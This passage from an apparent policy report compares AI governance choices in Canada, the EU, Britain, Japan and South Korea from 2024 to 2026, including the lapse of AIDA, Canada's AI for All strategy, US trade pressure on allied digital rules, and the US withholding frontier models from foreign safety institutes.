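Japan had no AI-specific duties to repeal, postpone or stop enforcing. It clearly reduced only one binding protection, the consent requirement in its privacy law, and it strengthened enforcement of that law at the same time. Ministers promised the AI Safety Institute more staff, but the published plans don't show how many people it has since hired or what access it has to models before release. The LDP's February 2024 draft comes closest to a dropped law, but the government had never committed to it.

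By this test, Japan hardly turned toward growth, even though its ministers talked about growth as much as anyone. If anything, its law has been moving in the opposite direction since the summer of 2026, but that shift depends on a bill that does not yet exist. The government plans to hold a public consultation first and is expected to submit the bill during the Diet's 2027 session.

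## Canada: the end of AIDA and the move to adoption

By the time Japan outlined its first binding duties for AI companies, Canada had already given up a much more detailed set. Justin Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022, and ministers hoped Canada would be the first country with such a law. The bill died in January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump took office. Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, chose not to bring it back.

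### What AIDA would have required

The first version of AIDA was short on detail. It would have required companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and "biased output" (unjustified worse treatment on grounds such as race or sex) before offering a "high-impact" AI system, but it left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* (2022) explained that the industry minister would enforce the law with help from a new AI and Data Commissioner. The law firm Blakes noted that offering a system likely to cause serious harm would become an offence.

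In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a parliamentary committee amendments that filled much of this gap. His department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), listed seven kinds of high-impact use:

- decisions about employment, including hiring
- decisions about who gets a service, and at what price
- identifying people, or judging their behaviour or state of mind, from biometric data
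- moderating and ranking online content
- health care and emergency services, except medical devices that existing law covered
- decisions by courts and tribunals
- police work

Under the amended bill, the developer of a program that ranks job applicants would have had to assess the harm it could do in intended and foreseeable uses, and design it so that people could oversee it. The company running the program would have had to keep records and let users comment on its performance. If the program caused serious harm, or if its safeguards would not have prevented such harm, the company would have had to stop using it until it was fixed and report the incident to the Commissioner. This would have applied even when only luck or outside help had averted the harm.

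Champagne also added duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Before first release, a provider would have had to assess the harm that foreseeable uses could cause, take measures against it and test whether those measures worked. It would have had to make its best efforts to let people recognise AI-generated content, and have an outside assessor check that it had met all these duties. The Commissioner could have entered a company's premises and tested its systems. Unlike the EU and South Korea, Canada set no computing threshold in its definition, so the duties could have covered a start-up's modest chatbot as well as a frontier model. Ministers could, however, have written lighter rules for some types of system.

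### Complaints from every side

AI developers feared being held responsible for what customers did with their systems, and worried about the cost of complying if Canada defined its terms differently from its trading partners. Opposition MPs complained that they could not tell what they were voting on. One said in March 2023 that the bill contained "a great deal of tautology", because it defined a high-impact system as one that met the criteria for a high-impact system in regulations not yet written, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

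Other critics saw a conflict of interest, because the minister who would enforce the law was also responsible for promoting the industry. Champagne's amendments moved the power to investigate to the Commissioner, but the Commissioner would still have worked inside the minister's department, and the minister would still have issued the orders. Some people also wanted the law to cover the government's own use of AI, which it did not.

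The consultations caused further resentment. *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*, an article on the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, cited a count by Andrew Clement, a retired computer science professor at the University of Toronto. Clement found that of the 253 organisations the government consulted on the bill, 216 were businesses or industry groups and only nine were civil society groups. In *Solomon’s Choice*, Canadian law professor Michael Geist said the government had rushed to copy the EU, and called the resulting bill "ill-considered" and out of step with the rest of the world.

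These critics wanted different changes. A clearer definition would have satisfied many companies and MPs, while an independent regulator would have addressed the concern about the minister. Neither change required abandoning the bill. Champagne argued in November 2023 that further delay would harm the economy because investors would avoid a country with uncertain rules. Britain's Peter Kyle made a similar argument for his own bill eight months later.

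### A death in the wrong month for the usual story

On 6 January 2025 Trudeau, who had lost the support of much of his party, announced he would resign. He also had parliament prorogued, which ended the session and stopped the bills still before it. AIDA lapsed at that point, according to KYE Protocol's *AIDA — Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Bill C-27, federal)*, a compliance checklist. After two and a half years, it had not passed even the House of Commons.

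AIDA died before Trump took office on 20 January and before JD Vance's speech in Paris on 11 February, so neither the new administration's policies nor the speech can have killed it. Trudeau's government showed no sign of having changed its mind about regulating AI. It signed the Paris statement, and before leaving office Trudeau signed the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025 and appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister in May. They could have reintroduced AIDA or proposed a better bill, and American policy could still have influenced that decision.

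### "Over-indexing" on regulation

Solomon said in Ottawa on 10 June 2025 that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and make sure its economy benefited from AI, according to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025). He would regulate in steps, starting with privacy and data protection. He said that the United States and China had "no desire to buy into any constraint or regulation" and that it would be a "waste of time" for Canada to act alone.

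He still said that Bill C-27, the larger bill containing AIDA, was "not gone", and that the government would have to re-examine it. paNOW's *Carney has sketched the broad strokes of an AI policy* (2025) reported that by December he planned to bring back the bill's privacy provisions but not AIDA's broad rules for AI.

The argument against Canada going it alone is weaker than it sounds. When Solomon spoke, the EU's AI Act was in force and South Korea had passed its own law, so Canada would have been acting without the two largest AI powers, but not alone. Champagne had written his amendments partly to align Canadian definitions with those of the EU and the OECD, so that a company could prepare for several markets at once. Solomon could still fairly say that a Canadian law would have done little to change how American developers trained their models, especially if they could afford to leave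 the Canadian market.

Solomon called his position a "sweet spot" between European over-regulation and the approach of the US and China. Heidi Tworek, a historian at the University of British Columbia, told the Canadian Press that the Trump administration's attitude made regulation harder to pass, but that Carney's government seemed more interested in innovation anyway. Later in June 2025 the government gave up its digital services tax under American pressure, but Solomon never said Washington had asked him to drop AIDA.

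Some businesses welcomed the speech. Mike Murchison, chief executive of Ada, a Canadian company that sells AI for customer service, proposed reintroducing Bill C-27 with measures to promote access to AI alongside the rules on risk.

### AI for All

Carney launched the national strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. The government aimed to raise the share of businesses using AI from just over 12% to 60% by 2034 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). It also aimed for C$200 billion of additional economic growth and 250,000 new jobs within five years.

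Reports differ on the cost of Canada's new national AI strategy. KPMG (2026) put it at more than C$2.3 billion, while the law firm Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) gave C$2.7 billion. The larger figure matches New Space Economy's list of programmes, which totals C$2.73 billion. The biggest is C$700 million for affordable computing power, followed by three C$500 million funds, one each for technology companies, regional projects, and business loans or investment. Some of the money was not new, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*.

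Trudeau had also promoted AI, allocating it C$2.4 billion in his 2024 budget, mostly for computing. Carney continued that policy but dropped the regulation that had gone with it.

The target of 60% adoption by 2034 may be less ambitious than it looks. In its November 2026 budget, the government reported that the share of firms using AI had risen from 6.1% in 2024 to 19.2% in 2026, or about 6.5 percentage points a year. Reaching the target would take about 5 points a year. Most of the recent rise came before the strategy could have had any effect.

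In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, ministers justified the strategy by arguing that "trust is not a brake on innovation", and called for "a safety-first approach grounded in law". Critics of the growth turn had used the same argument against other governments. The ministers cited a study that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI, and concluded that low trust and poor knowledge of AI were holding back its use. But the strategy also reports that 78% of firms that had not adopted AI said they did not see how it would help their products or services, and a safety law would not change that.

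In June, ministers introduced the legislation they had in mind as two bills, neither of which is a law about AI. Bill C-34 deals with online safety, including chatbots, and Bill C-36 deals with privacy (CityNews, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*, 2026). The table compares them with AIDA as Champagne wanted to amend it.

| | AIDA, with the 2023 amendments | The bills of June 2026 |
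|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | Assess and reduce harm and bias; allow human oversight; keep records; report serious incidents | Be open about automated decisions that significantly affect people |
| General-purpose models | Assess risks before release; test safeguards; have an outsider check compliance; report serious incidents | No duties aimed at the models themselves |
| Chatbots | Tell people they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise | Reduce the risk of harmful content; have a procedure for users at risk of suicide, self-harm or violence |
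| Supervision | A commissioner inside the industry department, with the minister issuing orders | A new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission |

The new commission could fine a company up to C$25 million or 5% of its global revenue for the most serious privacy offences. Solomon promised in September that it would have "teeth" (Nichols, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*, 2026). But officials expected to need 18 months to set it up. Rules against "surveillance pricing", in which a shop uses a customer's personal data to set their price, were unlikely to apply before 2028 (CityNews, *Ottawa’s new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028*, 2026).

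On the day of the launch, Michael Geist wrote in *AI for All, Details to Follow* that the government had found the money but deferred many of the hard choices. He thought it was right not to copy the EU, but he wanted a transparency law that would make companies disclose where they used AI and which works they had trained it on. Ministers instead offered further work on transparency and a voluntary certificate for trustworthy products. Geist also warned that privacy and online-safety laws would not deal with risks such as automated hiring or police use of AI.

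Bill C-36, introduced eleven days later, partly addresses his point about hiring. An applicant may find out that software helped to reject her, but the company would not have to check the software for bias before using it, which AIDA would have required. The bill updates privacy law for the private sector, so it does little about the police.

### What Canada kept

Canada kept its AI Safety Institute, which Trudeau's government had set up in 2024, and promised it another C$50 million to track new risks, conduct research and publish evaluations of AI models. This is less than 2% of the strategy's programme funding, and the same amount as a fund for artists and other creators who use AI. The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) nevertheless described safety as "paramount".

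If the institute spends the money evenly over five years, it will have an extra C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the annual budget of Britain's AISI. Its output is harder to judge because the strategy's chapter on safety describes what the institute will do but gives no count of the models it has tested, a figure AISI publishes for its own work.

Access to a powerful model also does not necessarily mean that the institute can test it. In June 2026 Solomon said the government could now use Anthropic's hacking-capable Mythos model. Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026) quoted him as saying that the access came through the country's cyber security centre. The access was meant for finding weaknesses in Canadian systems before attackers did, which is useful but different from checking whether the model is safe to release.

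In September 2026 Canada committed C$150 million, three times the institute's new funding, to LawZero, a Montréal organisation through which Yoshua Bengio is trying to develop safer AI. Germany added €100 million. Solomon called this a "very leading" role when a reporter asked whether Canada was leading international efforts on safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). Such research could eventually help every country, but it does not oblige any developer to use the results.

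The government also kept up its international work. On 13 October it renewed its partnership with Britain on AI security (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). Carney proposed a "technology stability" board to other leaders. In November Canada signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, alongside other countries and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Canada's Cohere, according to Nichols (*Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). By then Solomon was calling Canadians' safety the government's "number one priority", which he had not done in June 2025 (video in Jäger, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*, 2026).

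### Canada on the five questions

Canada had no binding AI-specific duties for companies in 2024, so it had none to repeal, postpone or stop enforcing. The safety institute gained money, and there is no public sign that it lost staff or access to models. Canada did worse than most of its allies on the fifth question, because it dropped a law it had promised and drafted, which included duties for the developers of frontier models.

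Canadians had probably lost very little from AIDA's failure by the end of 2026, because the government had planned to spend two years writing regulations after the bill passed. Even if Solomon had reintroduced it in June 2025 and parliament had passed it by December, the duties would not have started before the end of 2027. Careful companies might have begun preparing earlier, but no regulator could have punished those that didn't.

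Dropping a bad bill does not have to mean retreating from safety. Solomon could have met most of the objections to AIDA by replacing it with a shorter law and an independent regulator, and he partly did so. The new commission is meant to be more independent than AIDA's commissioner, and chatbot companies would have greater duties to users in danger than under AIDA. The commission's independence matters more now that the government plans to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, whose products the commission may have to regulate.

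However, he proposed nothing to replace AIDA's rules for general-purpose models. The main complaints about the bill were that it was vague and gave the minister too much power. Those complaints justified rewriting the duties to assess the risks of frontier models released in Canada and report serious incidents, but they did not justify dropping those duties. Canada did retreat on this point, although the commitment had never become law.

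Solomon said in June 2025 that Canada would not regulate alone. That reason for waiting has also become weaker, because since August 2026 the EU has been able to fine developers that neglect such duties, and Japan is preparing duties of its own.

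## What US pressure did

The United States pressed its allies hard over their digital rules in 2025, but only a small part of that pressure concerned AI safety. Most of the demands were about taxes on technology companies, content moderation and competition law. The allies gave way on some taxes and platform rules, but there is much less evidence that American demands affected their AI policies. News reports often treat these disputes as one quarrel over "tech regulation", which can make a tariff threat about a tax look like the reason an AI law was delayed.

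### What Washington asked for

The table is based on the official texts or published quotations from them, except for the entries on the April letter and the British dispute, which are based on press reports.

| Date in 2025 | American measure | What it covered | AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February | Presidential memorandum on "overseas extortion" | Digital taxes, content moderation, data rules, network fees | Not named |
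| April | Letter from the US Mission to the EU | The draft Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The main subject |
| July | US AI Action Plan | Exports of American AI, export controls, international AI governance | "Burdensome regulations" in general |
| 21 August | Joint statement with the EU | Tariffs, network fees, customs duties on data | Not named |
| 25 August | Post by Donald Trump | Digital taxes, online-content laws, competition rules | Not named |
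| September | Technology agreement with the UK | Joint research, AI policy and adoption | "Pro-innovation" policy |
| October | Technology agreement with Japan | Joint research, AI exports and policy | "Pro-innovation" policy |
| 14 November | Joint fact sheet with South Korea | Network fees, platform rules, data transfers | Not named |
| 16 December | Threat against European service companies | EU lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives | Not named |
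| December | Suspension of the UK agreement | Digital regulation, food standards, industrial goods | Not named |

Trump signed the February memorandum, the White House's *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines* (2025), ten days after Vance's speech in Paris. In it, he promised tariffs against governments that burden American companies unfairly. His main target was the digital services tax, which a government charges on the money large online companies earn from its residents, whether or not they make a profit there. He told trade officials to decide whether to reopen investigations into these taxes in six countries, including the UK, France and Italy. He also told them to find out whether EU or British rules push American companies to moderate content.

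He never mentioned AI, but he told officials to consider foreign regulations that could "inhibit the growth or intended operation" of American companies, and a law on frontier models might fit that description.

In August, Trump made a blunter threat of "substantial additional Tariffs" and limits on exports of American technology and chips (Washington Examiner, *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes on US tech*). *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech* (Butler, 2025) quotes his complaint about digital taxes, "Digital Services Legislation, and Digital Markets Regulations". The last two phrases closely match the names of two EU laws, the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms treat competitors. Trump named no country, but the Associated Press' *Trump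 vows retaliation against countries with digital rules targeting U.S. tech* (2025) reported that people took his post as a threat against the EU's rules for companies like Google, Apple and Meta.

In December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) threatened fees or restrictions on European services after the EU fined X, Elon Musk's social network, according to Reuters' *US threatens countermeasures after EU fine on Musk's X* (2025). The USTR named nine companies that benefit from open access to the American market. Neowin's *US warns EU of retaliatory action over "discriminatory" tech policies* lists all nine, including SAP, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral. Mistral therefore faced possible retaliation in a dispute that had little to do with AI. Bloomberg's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025) reported that the warning also extended to other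 countries that pursue "an EU-style strategy".

### The demands about AI

The April letter was the most direct American attack on an allied AI safety rule. The US sent it to the Commission and several European governments while experts were still drafting the Code of Practice (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025, *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*). *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli) reported that, according to people familiar with the letter, the US called the Code excessively burdensome and opposed adopting it in its current form. It also raised concerns about the AI Act as a whole and offered the Commission help from American technical experts.

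Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* went further, reporting that the US wanted the Code withdrawn. The letter is not public, so it is hard to know which account is right or how much of the letter concerned safety. American companies had complained about copyright as well as safety testing. Meta's Joel Kaplan had said in February that his company would make sure the administration understood its experience in Europe.

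The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) complained that too many international bodies had called for "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct, and proposed using American influence in those bodies to promote innovation. Its clearest threat to allies, however, was meant to make their export controls stricter. If an ally sold rivals sensitive technology that the US was withholding from them, Washington should consider secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. The plan also assigned CAISI, the American testing centre, to evaluate frontier models for cyber and weapons risks.

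The technology agreements were friendlier and vaguer. Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* quotes a commitment to work together on "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", and the Japanese memorandum, published by Japan's Cabinet Office (2025), has nearly the same phrase. The memorandum required no obvious change from Japan, which had passed its AI Promotion Act five months earlier. The Bletchley signatories had also used the word "pro-innovation", and in the British agreement, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the two governments described their existing legal regimes as pro-innovation.

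British ministers could cite the clause as a reason not to regulate, but they could also cite the agreement in support of more testing. According to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), CAISI and AISI would share methods, exchange staff and work to better understand the most advanced models.

### What the allies gave up

| Ally | American demand | Response | Did officials link the two? |
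|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Drop the digital services tax | Announced repeal, 29 June 2025 | Yes |
| EU | No network usage fees | Promised not to adopt or keep them, 21 August 2025 | Yes, in the joint statement |
| South Korea | No discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in digital rules | Made a joint commitment, 14 November 2025 | Yes, in the joint fact sheet |
| UK | Drop the digital services tax | Kept it | No concession |
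| EU | Do not adopt the draft Code of Practice | Published a revised Code, 10 July 2025 | No |
| EU | General complaints about the AI Act | Proposed delaying high-risk duties, 19 November 2025 | Disputed |

Canada is the clearest case. On 30 June 2025 it was due to start collecting a 3% tax on the revenue that large technology companies had earned from Canadian users since 2022. Trump had singled out this tax in his February memorandum. On 27 June he broke off trade talks over it, and two days later Canada's finance department announced that Canada would repeal the tax so that talks could resume. The talks restarted, but on 1 August Trump still raised the tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%.

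There is no record of a similar US demand about AIDA. The tax dispute shows that Canada would give way quickly to an open demand, but it is not evidence that Washington made one about AI.

The updated US trade deal with South Korea added a digital clause, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *What the Updated U.S.-Korea Trade Terms Signal for Investors and Policymakers*. In the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025), the two governments promised not to discriminate against American companies in digital rules, such as those on network usage fees and online platforms. Network usage fees are payments that telecoms companies want from firms such as Netflix for carrying their traffic. The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun expected President Lee's government to put its planned Online Platform Act on hold as a result.

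South Korea's science ministry published the draft decree with the grace period for its AI Basic Act two days before the fact sheet appeared. The timing and Washington's earlier complaints about Korean digital rules make a link possible, but the clause in the fact sheet does not mention the act, and companies had been asking for more time anyway.

Britain kept its digital tax despite US pressure. In May 2025 the US trade office said in USTR's *Fact Sheet* that it was "disappointed" by Britain's refusal to address the tax fully. In December the US paused implementation of a $40 billion technology deal over digital regulation and food standards, according to Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025). The British government had just confirmed that it would keep the tax, which raises about £800 million a year. "We'll stand our ground," a British official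 said, as quoted in City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*. These accounts of the dispute do not mention the promised British frontier AI bill. Ministers may have delayed that bill to please Washington, as anonymous Labour sources claimed, but the US did not publicly demand a delay.

### The disputed European delay

The suspicion that the EU weakened its AI rules for Washington predates the AI Omnibus. In March 2025, some lawmakers who had shaped the AI Act feared the EU was considering diluting parts of it in response to American lobbying and pressure from the Trump administration, according to Fortune (2025). In November, shortly before the Commission proposed the delay, the Financial Times cited a senior EU official who said Brussels had been in contact with the administration about adjusting the Act.

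The trade agreement suggests otherwise, because it does not mention the AI Act. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025), the EU made promises about several of its other laws by name. It promised to seek more flexibility in its carbon border levy, address American concerns about its deforestation rules, and work to ensure that two laws on corporate sustainability did not unduly restrict trade. It also promised to propose changes to the civil liability rules in one of those two laws. The digital clause commits both sides to tackling "unjustified digital trade barriers", a phrase broad enough to cover almost anything, but its specific promises concern network fees and customs duties on electronic transmissions.

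If the high-risk delay had been an important American demand, it would probably be among these promises. The EU might have wanted to keep such a politically awkward concession out of a published text, but nobody has produced evidence of a private deal.

The Commission consistently denied that it was giving way on its digital rules. When Trump threatened tariffs in August, a spokeswoman said that regulating economic activity in Europe was the EU's "sovereign right" (Bloomberg, *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US*, 2025). In December another spokesperson said that the rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies" (TechInformed, *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers after EU fines*). Neither statement was about the delay. When the press asked about it in November, the Commission said it had made no decision and still supported the Act.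 These denials are weak evidence, because the Commission would probably have said much the same if it had yielded.

The EU's choice of what to delay is better evidence of what US pressure did. The delay helped American sellers of hiring software and other high-risk products, but it also helped European manufacturers, banks and employers. It did not cover the duties on general-purpose models, which were the subject of the April letter.

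### Why the threats carried weight

Allies took these threats seriously because they depended on the US in several ways. Their most immediate concern was tariffs. Under the August agreement, the US would charge 15% on most European goods and would cut its tariffs on European cars only after the EU had formally proposed cutting its own tariffs. The US could therefore withhold the cut in car tariffs if the EU displeased it.

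In the same agreement, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and align its technology security requirements with American ones. It also planned to buy much more American military equipment. Four days later, Trump threatened to restrict chip exports to countries with digital rules he disliked. A European government planning a data centre would then have to worry about its chip supply as well as its own exports.

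Europe also depends on American companies for cloud computing, the computing power and storage that companies and public bodies rent. According to Draghi's 2024 report, three American companies held over 65% of the European market. None of the 2025 measures included a threat to cut off these services. But moving a hospital's or ministry's systems to another provider can take years, so officials may be cautious even without a threat.

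The US also depends on its allies. In the AI Action Plan, the White House acknowledged that America and its close allies hold near-monopolies on many components and processes for making chips. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Using this leverage would also hurt the allies, and the EU did not use it during the 2025 dispute.

In April 2026, Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, described the aim as "reducing over dependencies" and gaining "greater leverage over the issues that matter most" (Government Technology's *Tech secretary calls for greater control over AI to protect national security*). Two months later, the US government showed how quickly it could withdraw access to a frontier model.

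### Withholding the models

By 2026 the US government had become more interested in testing frontier AI. In May it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit models voluntarily for testing 30 days before general release. Lobbyists had reportedly got that period cut from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

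Ten days later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by foreign nationals, in a letter quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The reported reason was security. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) cites reports that an American company had warned officials about a way to bypass the safeguards and use the models' full hacking capabilities. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

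The EU gained access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days. The US lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House warned that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation that countries would need in a shared crisis.

AISI had tested both of those models before release. But on 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute early access, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told the chair of a Commons committee that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI released more models. The White House had asked both companies not to share them with AISI until American officials had tested them, according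 to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

A senior American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". AISI had nevertheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September. The Americans may have finished their own tests first, since they were asking for priority and had not announced a permanent ban. The policy was still a loss for Britain, because AISI had always needed the developers' consent and now needed the White House's as well.

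On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US had dropped the restriction (Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributed the change to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Narayan confirmed the change the next day and said AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. There is no sign that Britain had to weaken any rule in return.

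Narayan acknowledged that the arrangement might not last. He told Bloomberg, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed ..." (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

### Did the pressure fail?

There is a strong case that the EU kept its frontier safety rules despite US pressure. Its duties on general-purpose models fall largely on American companies, and the US government had objected to the Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. The Commission published the Code anyway, the duties began on time, and the AI Omnibus left them in place. In May 2025, an EU official told Euronews that American companies were "very proactive" in the drafting and that the change of administration did not seem to have altered their attitude.

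The Commission also began to use its powers despite further American objections. On 1 September 2026 it sent its first requests for information under the AI Act to more than 30 AI providers, mostly about safety and copyright. On the same day, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios launched the "Carolina Principles", which urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports both events. Japan had signed up to "pro-innovation" policy in October 2025, but it too later outlined binding duties for frontier AI.

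This case has two gaps. A questionnaire is a much lighter burden on a company than a fine, so the Commission had not yet shown that it would punish a large American developer under the AI Act. American pressure may also have stopped governments from proposing rules they had considered only in private, or softened the Code while experts were still writing it, as the lawmakers feared in March 2025.

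It is also unclear how hard Washington tried. It attacked the Code in a letter and offered technical advice, whereas it attacked digital taxes with tariffs and broke off trade talks. Europe kept the frontier duties despite US complaints, but it might not have kept them under a tariff threat aimed at those duties alone. Of the two countries that faced such pressure over their digital taxes, Canada gave in within two days, while Britain kept its tax and had its technology agreement suspended.

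## What else drove the turn: comparing the explanations

American pressure explains the end of Canada's digital tax much better than it explains anything the allies did about AI. Commentators have offered at least six other causes for the growth turn, and each predicts something that might not have happened:

- Weak growth and tight budgets made AI rules look too expensive. If so, economic plans should have come before the decisions on AI, and governments should have loosened other rules too.
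- New governments abandoned their predecessors' plans. In that case, policy should have changed when the people in charge did.
- Companies lobbied for lighter rules. The biggest lobbyists should then have got most of what they asked for.
- The Chinese developer DeepSeek alarmed governments with a cheap, capable model in January 2025. Little should have changed before that month.
- The dangers people had warned of in 2023 had not materialised. Governments that no longer believed in them should have cut safety testing as well as rules.
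- The rules were not ready to apply. Governments should then have delayed only those that lacked standards or guidance.

### What came before Trump

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, so his administration cannot have caused anything an ally decided before then. But governments could prepare for him once he was elected on 5 November 2024.

| Period | Decisions | Could the new administration's acts have caused them? |
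|---|---|---|
| Before the US election | The name "AI Action Summit" (May 2024); Japan's study group on AI law (July); Britain's Regulatory Innovation Office and the EU leaders' request for action on Draghi's report (October) | No |
| From the election to 20 January 2025 | The EU leaders' call for a "simplification revolution" (November); South Korea's AI Basic Act, with its low maximum fine (December); the end of AIDA and Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan (January) | No, but governments may have anticipated them |
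| After 20 January 2025 | Withdrawal of the EU's liability directive and AISI's new name (February); Britain's missed date for consulting on its bill (spring); Japan's AI Promotion Act (May); Canada's choice not to revive AIDA's AI rules (2025); South Korea's grace period and the proposed EU delay (November); the AI Omnibus (July 2026) | Possibly |

paNOW described Vance's speech in Paris as the beginning of a global shift, which is hard to square with the earlier decisions. But those decisions mostly set priorities, and most of the delays and dropped promises came later. AIDA is the main exception. Trump may have played an indirect part even there, since Trudeau's finance minister had resigned in December 2024 in a dispute over how to prepare for his threatened tariffs, which had nothing to do with AI.

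### Growth, budgets and new governments

Britain's economy was already weak when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, convened the Bletchley summit in 2023, so weak growth alone can't explain why policy changed later. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how pressure for growth increased under Labour. The party had promised the fastest sustained growth in the G7 while ruling out tax rises on working people and limiting borrowing. AI offered a way to improve public services without much more money, and the Tony Blair Institute had estimated possible savings of up to £40 billion a year.

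Ritchie and colleagues also give fear of losing foreign investment as "one possible reason" that ministers hesitated over the frontier bill. In 2024 Peter Kyle said he was dealing with companies that were "outspending our entire British state" on innovation, and that this called for "a sense of humility". He was therefore already wary of upsetting them before Trump took office.

In Canada, Paul Samson, who heads a research institute on international governance, told the Canadian Press that Mark Carney needed productivity growth and thought AI could provide some of it. Lighter regulation costs a government almost nothing, and Carney had little new money to offer. His first budget included C$925.6 million for AI computing, but C$800 million of that came from existing allocations, paNOW reported.

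The best evidence for the growth explanation is that the Commission was also loosening rules unrelated to AI, including those on farming, chemicals and pesticides. Neither DeepSeek nor doubts about AI risk could explain those changes. In February 2025, the Commission also withdrew a proposal on patents needed for technical standards, although Parliament had approved it, according to World Commerce Review's *The EU's digital deregulation push*.

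Changes of government explain less of the turn. Britain's Labour government promised a law on frontier AI when it took office, then delayed it under the same prime minister. Ursula von der Leyen led both the Commission that proposed the AI Act and the one that proposed delaying it. South Korea's new president inherited a lenient law, and Japan's ruling party stayed in power. Canada is the only case where a new leader clearly chose a different course, and he came from the same party as his predecessor.

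The EU also elected a new Parliament in June 2024. Social Europe's *Omnibus to Nowhere* argues that this gave deregulation an unprecedented majority. On 13 November 2025, six days before the Commission proposed the AI delay, the centre-right European People's Party worked with far-right groups to weaken a law on large companies' "duty of care". The AI Omnibus passed by large majorities and did not depend on that alliance, but the new majority may have made the Commission more willing to propose the delay.

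### DeepSeek and the warnings of 2023

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for R1's base model cost under $6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. On 27 January the American chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for a company.

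Politicians could draw opposite conclusions from this. If a capable model was so cheap, a European or Korean company might catch up, and rules could hinder it. China also seemed closer behind the US than many had assumed, which strengthened the argument that democracies shouldn't slow down. But a powerful model that anyone can download is also harder to control, which is a reason to worry more about safety.

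The first official reactions to DeepSeek in allied countries were restrictions. Italy's data-protection authority moved to block the service within days, and in February its South Korean counterpart had new downloads of the app suspended. Kyle told AISI that month to test open models as well as closed ones, which may also have been a response.

DeepSeek's release cannot explain why AIDA lapsed two weeks earlier, or the EU's simplification campaign. It might help explain why Britain stopped giving dates for its bill, which ministers were still promising on 13 January. But the timing fits Trump's return to office equally well, and Ritchie and colleagues do not mention DeepSeek among the reasons for Labour's hesitation.

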